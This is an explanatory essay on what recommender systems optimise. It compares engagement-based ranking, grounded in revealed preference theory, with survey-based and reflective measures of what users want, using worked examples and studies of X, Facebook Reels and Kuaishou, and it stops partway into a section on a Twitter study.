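# What recommender systems should optimise instead of revealed preference

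## How a feed is ranked, and what revealed preference assumes

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a very large stock to show a particular user, and puts them in order. Recommenders fill social media feeds, line up the next song or video on streaming services, choose stories in news apps and suggest products in online shops. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can work without a query, so the feed is already there when the user opens the app.

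The software that ranks a feed orders items to maximise a quantity called the ranking objective. On most large platforms, this quantity consists mainly of predictions about behaviour, such as how likely the user is to click on a post, watch it to the end, like it or reply to it. This assumes that people's behaviour shows what they want. Economists call a preference inferred from someone's behaviour a *revealed preference*. Critics answer that people often click on things they do not value, and some have proposed that platforms rank instead by what users report in surveys, by their satisfaction months later, or by instructions users write themselves.

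### From a stock of items to a feed

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe a design that many commercial systems share. They call their description greatly simplified, and it matches no single company's product. But the authors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, and the practitioners among them drew on their own work.

Before a user opens the feed, moderators and automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules. When the user opens it, a fast, rough filter cuts the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand *candidates*. This filter lets through too many items rather than too few, because a slower and more careful stage follows.

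In that slower stage, called ranking, machine-learning models predict how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in each of several ways. The predictions use dozens or hundreds of signals about the content, the user and the moment, such as the time of day or the video now playing. Most recommenders also look for patterns across users, such as people who liked one item also liking another, so predictions about one person depend partly on other people's choices.

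A feed has only one order, so the platform must turn its several predictions into one number per item. The usual way is a weighted sum:

score = Σ weight × predicted probability

The sum has one term for each kind of behaviour the platform counts, and each weight reflects how much the operator values one act of that kind. Real scores often include other terms, such as a rating of the source's credibility.

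Up to this point the system has evaluated each item separately, which can produce a lopsided feed. *Beyond Engagement*, the non-profit Partnership on AI's account of a workshop it held in September 2020, gives the example of a naive news ranker that fills all ten top slots with articles about Trump because each one scores well. Many platforms therefore add a final step, re-ranking, which compares items with one another and reorders, removes or adds some, usually to vary the topics and sources. The term also covers changes that an outsider, such as a researcher using a browser extension, makes to a feed after the platform's own system has produced it.

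Suppose a platform is scoring four posts for one user's feed: a political quarrel, a friend's news, an explainer on a public issue and a comedy clip. The platform gives a click a weight of 1, a like 2 and a reply 10.

| Post | Click (weight 1) | Like (weight 2) | Reply (weight 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political quarrel | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| Friend's news | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
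| Comic clip | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Explainer | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The quarrel scores 1 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.40, so it ranks first. Replies contribute 1.00 of that, though the predicted chance that the user will write one is only one in ten. The comic clip, which the user is most likely to click on, ranks third.

The order depends heavily on the weights. If the operator cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 1 and changes nothing else, the comic clip leads with 0.61, the friend's news follows with 0.58, and the quarrel drops to third with 0.50, even though the user's predicted behaviour is the same. The explainer trails the friend's news on clicks, likes and replies, so no choice of positive weights can rank it above the friend's news. If this user would be glad to have read the explainer, the platform needs another kind of signal to find that out.

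*Engagement* is behaviour that a platform records in ordinary use, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Stray and colleagues define it more narrowly, as those behaviours that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. On that definition, a click matters as an indicator of value, and one can ask how good an indicator it is. Survey answers do not count as engagement, because filling in a questionnaire is not part of normal use of the product.

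### Why platforms settled on behaviour

The first recommenders asked people for their opinions. GroupLens, which appeared in the mid-1990s to help readers cope with the volume of posts on Usenet, the main discussion forum of the early internet, invited them to rate each post with a single keystroke. It then predicted a reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix's early systems used star ratings in much the same way. But most people would not rate every post they read or film they watched, according to the Partnership on AI. Designers therefore turned to things users did anyway, such as opening a headline or buying a product, and by the mid-2000s Google News was using each reader's click history to choose stories.

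Stray and colleagues say that behavioural data is many orders of magnitude more plentiful than anything surveys or paid raters can provide, and collecting it takes no extra effort from anyone. Surveys tire people out, and those who answer may not resemble those who don't. Settings that let users steer the feed directly have the same weakness. Practitioners at the 2020 workshop reported that only one or two percent of their users adjusted a control, though the figure is informal and participants acknowledged that badly designed controls might explain it. Even at ten times that rate, most people would still have the default feed.

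Companies also had a commercial reason to rank by engagement, because a feed that nobody clicks on goes unused. This applies to subscription services and publicly funded broadcasters as much as to businesses that sell advertising. The Partnership on AI names the BBC among the organisations where engagement dominated recommendations in practice.

Designers treated some behaviours as more informative than others. Early systems often ranked items only by the chance of a click, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) describe in *What are you optimizing for?* how Yahoo and Facebook then introduced dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before coming back. Dwell time is harder to fake than a click, but using it still means inferring what people want from how they behave.

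### What economists meant by revealed preference

That inference has a longer history in the theory of consumer demand. Economists once explained purchases by saying that each buyer maximises utility, an inner quantity of satisfaction. By the 1930s many had stopped treating utility as measurable and spoke only of indifference, meaning the combinations of goods between which a person has no preference. In a 1938 article in *Economica*, Paul Samuelson argued that this change did not go far enough. If introspection gives no knowledge of utility, critics could fairly say that it gives no knowledge of indifference either, so even the modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

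Samuelson proposed starting from purchases instead. Ten years later, again in *Economica*, he described how to infer which combinations of goods a buyer prefers by comparing what they would have cost at different prices. The buyer's conduct in the market reveals a pattern of preference, he wrote, "if there is such a consistent pattern", and much of the theory depends on that condition.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) give the modern statement of the theory in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. A shopper who buys bundle x when bundle y costs no more reveals a preference for x over y. Samuelson's *weak axiom* requires that she never reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. Suppose that in the first week apples and loaves cost 1 each, and she buys four apples and one loaf for 5 when two of each would have cost 4. In the second week apples still cost 1 but a loaf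 costs 3, and she buys two of each for 8 when four apples and one loaf would have cost 7. She has broken the axiom, because each week she passed over a cheaper bundle that she bought in the other week. If she always prefers to have more, no fixed ranking of the two bundles fits both purchases.

In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the test to longer chains of choices. Under his *strong axiom*, a shopper who reveals a preference for x over y and for y over z must not reveal one for z over x. In practice, researchers have a finite list of prices and purchases. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that such a list passes a slightly relaxed version of the strong axiom if and only if the purchases maximise some utility function. A researcher can therefore check mechanically whether a household's receipts fit a utility function.

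A successful test shows only that the shopper has behaved as if she were maximising something. Afriat's theorem does not identify what that is. In older models, preference came first, often with a definite content such as pleasure, and choice followed from it. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains how revealed preference theory reverses this order, starting with choice and treating the preference ordering as only a formal representation of it. Consistency is then a property of the choices, whatever the motive behind them.

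Scholars disagree about whether Samuelson wanted to remove the mind from economics altogether. In his course notes, Alan Isaac presents the 1938 article as an attempt to free demand theory from utility, and adds that by 1947 Samuelson accepted that the two approaches could complement each other. Moscati (2019) argues in *Not a behaviorist* that the usual portrait of Samuelson is misleading, and that from about mid-1938 he favoured ordinal utility, which ranks options without measuring how much better one is than another.

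The same disagreement continues in the later literature on what a preference is, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences. Behaviourists such as the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold that standard economics does not deal with mental processes, so a preference is just a pattern in choices. Mentalists such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman reply that preferences are states of mind, choices are actions, and a person's beliefs affect which choice a preference leads to. Someone choosing a university course, for example, acts on a guess about where it will lead. Similarly, a user clicks a headline on a guess about the article and finds out afterwards whether the guess was right.

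### From consistent choice to what is good for people

None of the axioms is about welfare. A person who buys cigarettes every week at every price easily passes the test, but this alone doesn't show that smoking is good for him. To draw conclusions about welfare from choices, an economist has to add a premise. Dalton and Ghosal observe that standard normative economics, the branch that judges which outcomes are better for people, assumes that the preferences revealed in choice are identical to those that represent a person's best interests. One can reject this assumption and still accept everything Samuelson and Afriat proved.

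There is also a general reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Amartya Sen, to doubt that people's choices show what makes them better off. People choose partly out of concern for others, a sense of justice, or loyalty to a tradition. Satisfying their preferences need not make them better off if "preference" covers all of these motives, and a definition limited to what makes them better off no longer explains their choices. The philosopher James Fanciullo concludes in *On Sense and Preference* that the word has two senses, only one of which is closely connected with welfare.

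Like revealed preference theory, ranking by engagement infers what people prefer from what they choose, and it usually also assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. A feed is a less favourable setting for these assumptions than a shop. The consumer in economics knows the prices and has a budget, while the user of a feed sees a handful of options that the platform has just arranged, and the arrangement can alter the choice. A standard example in the philosophical literature is a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her tastes are the same in both cases, but someone who saw only her refusal would infer that she prefers no fruit.

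Engagement ranking also doesn't check whether a user's choices are consistent, as economists do before they infer a preference from them. It estimates probabilities and sorts by the result, whether or not a single ordering lies behind the user's clicks. The weights can't be inferred from clicks or replies, so the operator has to set them. In the invented feed, the operator decided that one reply counts as much as ten clicks. That is a judgement about value, and the user whose preferences the score supposedly reveals had no part in it.

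### Stated and considered preference

A *stated preference* is what a person reports when asked about a single item or a whole feed. When Facebook asks a user whether a post was worth her time, her answer is a stated preference, while the click that opened the post is a revealed one. Economists can treat the answer as another piece of behaviour or as a report by someone with privileged access to her own mind.

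A *considered preference* is what a person would choose with adequate information, good options and self-control. It is close to what the philosopher Richard Arneson calls "ideally considered preferences", the preferences a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, without errors of reasoning. Nobody can observe a considered preference directly, so clicks and survey answers are only evidence of it.

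What a person opens, what she says she values, and what she would prefer on reflection can all differ. The user of the invented feed might open the quarrel, say in a survey that the friend's news was the best item, and decide after thinking it over that she would rather have more explainers.

Critics dispute the idea that people's considered judgments reveal their real preferences. In welfare economics, *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects to treating departures from rational choice as mistakes and then reconstructing what people would have preferred without them. The paper argues that this presupposes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives little reason to believe in one. The objection is strongest against an analyst who works out other people's considered preferences on their behalf. It is weaker against giving people better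 conditions in which to judge for themselves. For example, Stray and colleagues suggested in their 2021 paper showing users a summary of what they watched and read over the past month, giving them time to think about it, and then asking how well it matches their goals.

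## Why behaviour can misreport what people want

The case for ranking a feed by engagement depends on four premises:

1. People's actions express their preferences.
2. When people acted, they had adequate options and adequate information about them.
3. The person who acts is the person whose welfare counts.
4. Every kind of engagement is evidence that the user values the item.

If all of these are true, a feed that maximises engagement gives users what they want. Any one of them can be false while the others are true, and the fix depends on which one is false. A platform that counts angry replies as approval can change the weight it gives to replies, but that won't help users who keep scrolling after they want to stop.

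### Actions aimed at the next feed

A user who would enjoy a silly video may scroll past it because she expects one click to fill her feed with similar videos. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) calls such a user strategic because she adapts her actions to get better recommendations later, based on her beliefs about how the algorithm uses them. A naive user would click. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, describe a participant who once liked a conspiracy-theory post and then received many similar posts, all unwanted.

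The strategic user acts on a preference about tomorrow's feed, so her behaviour can mislead the recommender even if she has no weakness of will. If she has guessed correctly how the algorithm works, she gets the feed she intended and little harm follows. Otherwise, the recommender infers something she never meant to convey. Because recommenders pool data across users, her skip also lowers the video's predicted appeal to similar users, some of whom would have been glad to see it.

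### What readers could choose from, and what they knew

People can click only on what the feed offers, and they have to decide before reading it. In news, publishers also influence what people find. *The distorting effects of producer strategies* (Stewart, Arechar and colleagues, 2024) models this as a repeated game in which an outlet decides whether each story will be true or false, and readers decide whether to engage with it, often without being able to tell which it is.

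In the model, an outlet that wants to spread falsehoods does best by mixing true and false stories. It publishes more false stories when engagement rises, and returns to true ones when readers drift away, until they come back. Suppose every reader wants the truth, and readers engage with 60 percent of stories while they trust the outlet but only 20 percent after they lose that trust. If the outlet publishes its false stories while readers trust it and its true ones while they don't, the false stories get three times as much engagement per story as the true ones.

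The result depends on readers being somewhat inattentive. Those who check stories carefully engage more with the true ones, even when the outlet is trying to mislead them.

Stewart and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real data. They asked 511 people from the general population, and 119 Twitter users who had shared links to fake news, what they preferred to engage with. Both groups strongly preferred accurate stories. But when the researchers combined 20,000 accuracy ratings of 1,000 stories from 40 outlets with Facebook engagement figures, they found that misinformation sites tended to get more engagement from their less accurate stories, and mainstream sites from their more accurate ones.

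These stated preferences and the Facebook figures come from different people, so the data don't prove that the outlets' strategies caused the pattern. But the model shows that the pattern can arise even if people have no taste for falsehood. A recommender trained on the Facebook figures could easily infer such a taste, and would then supply more false stories.

### A user with two selves

Even a well-informed person can do things she would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl. That would have been fine with salad, but this guest is hoping that someone will take the crisps away.

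Their mathematical model assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from how the platform interprets behaviour, not from the pursuit of profit.

The user in the model consists of two decision-makers. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. *System 2* is reflective and looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues borrow these names from psychology without relying on the theory behind them, and they treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences. Items arrive one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

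- **Value (v̄)** is what an average item is worth to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
- **The outside option (W)** is what the user would gain by spending the same time elsewhere. An item's net benefit is therefore v̄ − W.
- **Span (q)** is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. With probability 1 − q it is done, and further items are worth nothing to it.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

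A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. Once system 2 is done, the user can leave only when an item fails to grip system 1. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W, because she could have been doing something else. So:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

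System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Moreishness both lengthens the session and lowers utility. We can calculate the size of each effect by setting W at 1 and starting with a feed that has no moreishness, a span of 0.5 and a value of 3.

| Feed | p | q | v̄ | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
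| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Some moreishness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| High moreishness | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| The most the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Beyond that | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Longer interest, same value | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Longer interest, lower value | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, sessions triple in length and the user's utility falls from 4 to 0. A platform that measures only session length sees steady improvement until, just past 0.8, the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero utility.

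Three of the feeds in the table have an average session of five items, but their utilities are 1, 10 and 2.5. The platform can't tell them apart by session length, and neither could a well-meaning outsider, such as the maker of a browser extension that re-ranks the feed based on the user's past activity.

The feed in the last row has no moreishness, but it lengthens sessions and leaves the user worse off than at the start. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this case to a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. They prove that if the feed that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish or have both a longer span and a lower value.

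Moreish content is often also more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for people. If value rises with moreishness, so that v̄ = 3 + p, and everything else stays as it was at the start, utility peaks at about 4.2, when p is roughly 0.29. A platform that maximised engagement would raise p to about 0.85, where sessions average nearly eight items and utility is back to zero.

Engagement is a good target when the available content resembles salad, meaning that none of it is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. If p never exceeds a small number α, and v̄ always stays within β of some v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

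2β × (session length under the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α).

With α at 0.05, β at 0.1, v₀ at 3 and a best session of two items, the loss is at most 0.56 out of a utility of about 4. The case for engagement ranking therefore depends partly on a fact about the content that the platform can't determine from its engagement figures.

A recommender system's designer can look for clues that people's behaviour doesn't match what they want. If many people leave straight after a reminder to take a break, the content was probably holding them longer than they wanted. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip far more than that of science videos, gossip is probably harder to stop watching. Both inferences depend on the designer being right about how breaks and autoplay affect people.

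Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their theoretical model to data from a real platform. The model leaves out habit and changing tastes, and it assumes that users can accurately predict how much good a visit will do them. It also gives no weight to system 1's enjoyment, so someone who values an hour of idle scrolling after a hard day for its own sake will estimate smaller losses. The objection to an "inner rational agent" in welfare economics applies here too, because the researchers chose in advance which of the two selves counts. That choice is easier to accept when the user herself, before opening the app, would ask for a shorter session.

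Some experimental evidence fits the idea of two selves. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the items that matched their actual wants, and they enjoyed them more. But they felt that their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A platform that measured only choice and enjoyment would still have favoured these items.

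More behavioural data may not correct the error. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than reflective judgments because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person, so a system trained to predict behaviour will favour them. The paper reports no new measurements to support this argument.

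### Likes, replies and reading

The invented score in the previous section added up clicks, likes and replies as if they were different amounts of the same thing. In practice, they can give conflicting evidence about what a person wants.

*Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement* (Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan, 2026) reports experiments on a copy of a social media site filled with a politically balanced set of posts. Participants scrolled for two minutes, seeing only the opening of each post, and could click "Read more", like a post or share it. In one British study and three American ones, people's politics predicted what they liked and shared much more strongly than what they opened to read. A recommender that learned from likes would therefore show people a narrower range of political views than one that learned from reading. The gap might be smaller on a real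 platform, where a post's politics can be more obvious from the start and people may avoid opening posts from the other side.

Some engagement expresses hostility. *Outrage Drives Online Users to Engage with Ideology Inconsistent Political Content* reports field studies that showed paid political posts to over half a million Americans on Facebook. People were more likely to engage with posts for causes they opposed, such as gun control for conservatives, than with posts they agreed with. The paper attributes this to outrage. *Rage clicks*, a Tulane University press release on research led by the marketing scholar Daniel Mochon, calls it a "confrontation effect". An angry reply shows that the post mattered to the user, but it is poor evidence that she wants another one like it.

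In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined what this might do to a whole feed. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured how much each participant cared about the 19 values in Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as tradition, caring and societal security.

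A browser extension then collected each participant's Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their For You feed, which X's algorithm selects. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers used these labels to estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed, an effect they call amplification.

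For each person, they compared the order of the values by personal importance with their order in the feeds. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other. People's values correlated at 0.302 with those in posts from the accounts they followed, with no difference between the parties, but at −0.150 with what the algorithm amplified. So users had chosen accounts that broadly suited them, but the algorithm tended to pick less suitable posts from those accounts. It favoured posts expressing conformity to rules, societal security and tradition, and demoted posts expressing caring and dependability.

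| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What users believed it amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| The same users' likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| The same users' reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| The same users' replies | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Likes and reposts went to posts that matched people's values. Replies matched those values much less well, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. The paper's figures don't support so broad a claim, since replies made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement.

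Replies could still have a large effect because X weighted them heavily. Epstein and colleagues cite code that the company published in 2023, which gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a 2 percent chance of a reply adds more to a post's score than a 50 percent chance of a like. If Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm may show them more such posts, which they then argue with too.

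This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The data on individual behaviour cover 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. They also found that the platform's most engaged-with posts tended to express values closer to those of Republicans, which could explain some of the difference between the parties. In their replication, the correlation for amplification was −0.199 among Democrats and 0.037 among Republicans. The partisan gap is therefore better established than the claim that X's feed works against everyone's values.

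X has since changed its algorithm, according to its former head of product, Nikita Bier. In a reply quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote that the prediction of replies had been the biggest reason people saw ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to attract engagement. He said the company had therefore boosted the reply prediction fifteenfold for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The quoted reply includes no data to check that reduction. If Bier is right, X improved its feed using behaviour alone, by treating replies to friends differently from replies to strangers.

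### Wanting good sources and opening poor ones

A person's general values differ from what she wants from a feed. Kim and colleagues asked more directly whether young adults engage with the kinds of news source they say they want. In late 2024 they surveyed American social media users aged 18 to 24, then interviewed 20 of them.

In the survey, participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal news feed. Half the posts came from good sources: a news outlet that the rating company NewsGuard considers reliable, a fact-checker and two scientific publications. The others came from a poorly rated outlet, a conspiracy site and a hyper-partisan page on each side of politics.

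Participants gave significantly more coins to the good sources, but they were not significantly more likely to engage with them. This can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded four people who didn't show it. To qualify, a participant had to engage with a poor source in the mock feed and then give that kind of content no more than one coin. The two tasks also differed in time pressure as well as method. The feed had a timer, while the coin task gave participants time to think, which is one reason to treat the coins as closer to a considered preference.

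In the interviews, each participant designed a news feed from 15 posts for one of three imaginary users: a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative. When explaining their choices, participants mentioned accuracy and a balance of views most often, and only five mentioned entertainment. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled it less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants put more trustworthy sources at the top, with about the same mixture of political views.

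Four participants produced a ranking similar to the engagement ranking. Two of them had deliberately thought like a company trying to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy and educational feed but knew too little about American news outlets to put one together. Asking these two what they wanted would not have been enough, because they also needed help recognising it.

The interview results are weaker evidence of inner conflict than the survey results, because the participants were choosing for someone else and the engagement ranking reflected the reactions of Facebook users in general. Comparing the participants' choices with that ranking shows that what young people think another person should see differs from what Facebook users react to.

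### What can be said for behaviour

People can state a wish without giving anything up. A person who gives three coins to a science magazine in a survey loses nothing, while a person who reads the magazine gives up part of her evening. Kim and colleagues limited the coins so that people had to choose between kinds of content, but nobody had to live with the resulting feed. The researchers concede that people's "true" preferences may be impossible to establish. These problems are a good reason not to treat a survey answer as the truth about what someone wants, but a weaker reason to trust clicks, which also require almost no sacrifice. Spending time on content is a real sacrifice, but in the two-selves model the user spends some of that time after she has stopped wanting to.

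The objection that people don't mean what they say in surveys has little force against the study of X, because the study also found that one kind of behaviour conflicted with another. The accounts people followed and the posts they liked and reposted agreed with their stated values, while Democrats' replies did not. Anyone who disregards the survey still has to decide whether a repost or a reply is the better guide to what people want. A stronger objection is that people can care about tradition in life without wanting posts about it. The ranking tool in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) partly addresses this by letting users choose how much weight each value gets in their feed.

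People may also give answers that make them look good. Barrie and colleagues note that survey respondents often misremember or misrepresent what they read and watch. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by not labelling the posts as good or bad, and by having people design feeds for someone else. Participants could still have given their coins to whatever they thought a sensible person would choose. The wish to look good also affects public behaviour, and may partly explain why reposts, which other people can see, matched users' stated values so closely. Private reading is less open to this distortion, though it leaves room for impulse.

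Finally, people can quit a service, and this behaviour is harder to dismiss as talk or as an attempt to impress a researcher. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend that platforms track the number of active users alongside the length of their sessions. If a change to the feed lengthens the sessions of those who stay but drives others away, the platform is probably showing people content they don't value. If both numbers rise, people are more likely to value what they see. A platform can check this with an A/B test, which shows different versions of the feed to randomly chosen groups.

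Counting departures improves on session length alone, but it sets a low standard. The user in the worked example leaves only when her utility would fall below zero, so the platform can reduce it from 4 to just above 0 without losing her. If she does leave, her departure doesn't identify the items that caused it. People who stay may not be getting what they want either. Twitter's engagement-ranked timeline kept people on the platform longer, but *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that they only slightly preferred its tweets to those in a chronological timeline.

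## Asking people about single items and predicting their answers

A platform can ask users whether a post was worth their time. In practice, platforms ask a small sample of users and train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. They then use the prediction in the ranking score, either alongside predicted clicks and replies or instead of them.

### From a few answers to a score for every post

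The operator first has to choose a question. Users of Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests (Meta, *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback*, 2026). Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and accepts "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" (Li, He and colleagues, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, 2026). Researchers at Meta have also proposed asking whether people intend to come back for similar content (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, *Retentive Relevance*, 2025). A viewer can answer such questions differently for the same video. Celebrity gossip might match her interests and satisfy her for a minute, but she might still say that it wasn't worth her time.

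The platform then has to correct for who answers. Suppose 500 heavy users and 500 light users of the app watch a clip. Forty heavy users and ten light users answer the survey, and 32 of the heavy users and 3 of the light users say the clip was worth their time. If the platform counts every answer equally, 35 out of 50 people approve, or 70 percent.

But 8 percent of the heavy users answered and only 2 percent of the light ones. *Inverse propensity weighting* corrects for this by dividing each answer by the probability of receiving it. Each heavy user's answer counts for 12.5 viewers and each light user's for 50, so approval falls to (32 × 12.5 + 3 × 50) / 1,000, or 55 percent. The correction works only if the people who answered resemble the others in their group. If light users mostly answer when a video has annoyed them, the weights will exaggerate the annoyance. Meta weights its responses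 for both sampling and nonresponse, but still lists survey bias among the problems it wants to reduce.

Next, the platform trains a model to predict the answers. Meta's model takes the main ranking system's predictions about behaviour as inputs, along with features of the user and the video, and outputs the probability that the user will be satisfied. The platform still uses behaviour, but as evidence of how the user would answer. It no longer has to decide how many clicks a reply is worth, because the model can estimate how much a likely reply raises or lowers the chance that a user will call a post worthwhile.

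The answers are scarce. Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5 percent of video views, and users click on fewer than 2 percent of those questionnaires, which is less than one click for every 10,000 views. If the company simply mixed these answers with its data on clicks and watch time, they would have almost no effect on the model.

Li and colleagues therefore gave the survey answers a small set of parameters of their own, which the behavioural data cannot change. The system learns these from pairs of videos with different answers. If s₁ is its score for the video with the better answer and s₂ its score for the other, the training process tries to reduce

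loss = −log σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The loss is 0.31 when the better video scores one point higher and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so training pushes the two scores into the right order. A further term pulls the main ranking model toward the order that the survey answers support. In tests, removing the separate parameters hurt performance more than removing any other part of the design.

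A platform therefore needs only enough answers to learn how they relate to data it already records, not an answer from every user. It will still predict poorly for people it knows little about, and Meta says it needs to serve users with sparse histories better.

### The four posts again

Suppose the model predicts a 0.8 chance that the user of the invented feed will call the explainer worth her time, 0.7 for the friend's news, 0.5 for the comic clip and 0.2 for the political quarrel. If the platform ranks by these predictions alone, the explainer comes first and the quarrel last. Ranking by engagement would not put the explainer first.

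Most platforms would combine the engagement scores with the survey predictions. The engagement scores run up to 1.40 and the predictions are probabilities, so the operator might divide each engagement score by 1.40 to put both on a scale from 0 to 1, then average the two.

| Post | Engagement ÷ 1.40 | Predicted "worth my time" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's news | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Political quarrel | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
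| Explainer | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Comic clip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The friend's news now leads, but the quarrel is still second, even though the user would probably say it was a waste of time. The order depends on the weight given to the survey prediction. The quarrel stays on top until that weight reaches about 0.44, the friend's news leads from there to about 0.79, and the explainer leads only above that. At a weight of 0.1, the order is the same as with engagement alone.

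A company can therefore truthfully say that it ranks by what users tell it in surveys while hardly changing anyone's feed. Meta describes the boost its Reels system gives videos with high predicted interest as "modest" and does not publish the weight.

### What Meta's percentages measure

Meta compared its survey-trained model with the older rules it had used to guess people's interests. When the older rules classed a video as a match for a user's interests, the user agreed 48.3 percent of the time. This measure, called *precision*, rose to 63.2 percent with the new model. *Recall*, the share of matching videos that a system identifies, rose from 45.4 to 66.1 percent. *Accuracy*, the share of all its judgments that are correct, rose from 59.5 to 71.5 percent.

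Social Media Today, a trade publication, reported that the alignment of Meta's recommendations with users' true interests had risen from 48.3 percent to more than 70 percent. This seems to compare the old precision with the new accuracy. Precision rose by about 15 percentage points. Neither precision nor accuracy measures how much of a person's feed matches her interests.

Meta's post doesn't give the share of videos that users rated as matches, but the three measures imply about 39 percent if Meta tested both systems on the same answers. We can then work out what each system did with 1,000 surveyed views, of which about 393 were matches.

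| Per 1,000 surveyed views | Older rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Classed as a match | 369 | 411 |
| Classed as a match, and the user agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |

The new model found 82 more matches than the older rules. But labelling every view "no match" would have been correct for 607 of the 1,000 views, slightly more than the older rules got right, so part of the improvement reflects how poor those rules were. More than a third of the videos that the new model classed as matches were not matches.

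Meta also ran an A/B test with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ones fell by 6.84 percent, while total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Meta had trained the model to predict answers to the same kind of survey, so the improved ratings show that the model does what Meta built it to do. They are weaker evidence that people are better off, because Meta asked people whether a video matched their interests, not whether they were glad to have watched it.

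### Ranking Twitter by what users said they wanted

Neither company reports how its surveys affected political content. Smitha Milli and colleagues examined this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025). They ran the study in February 2023 with 806 American users of Twitter (now X), some of whom took part more than once.

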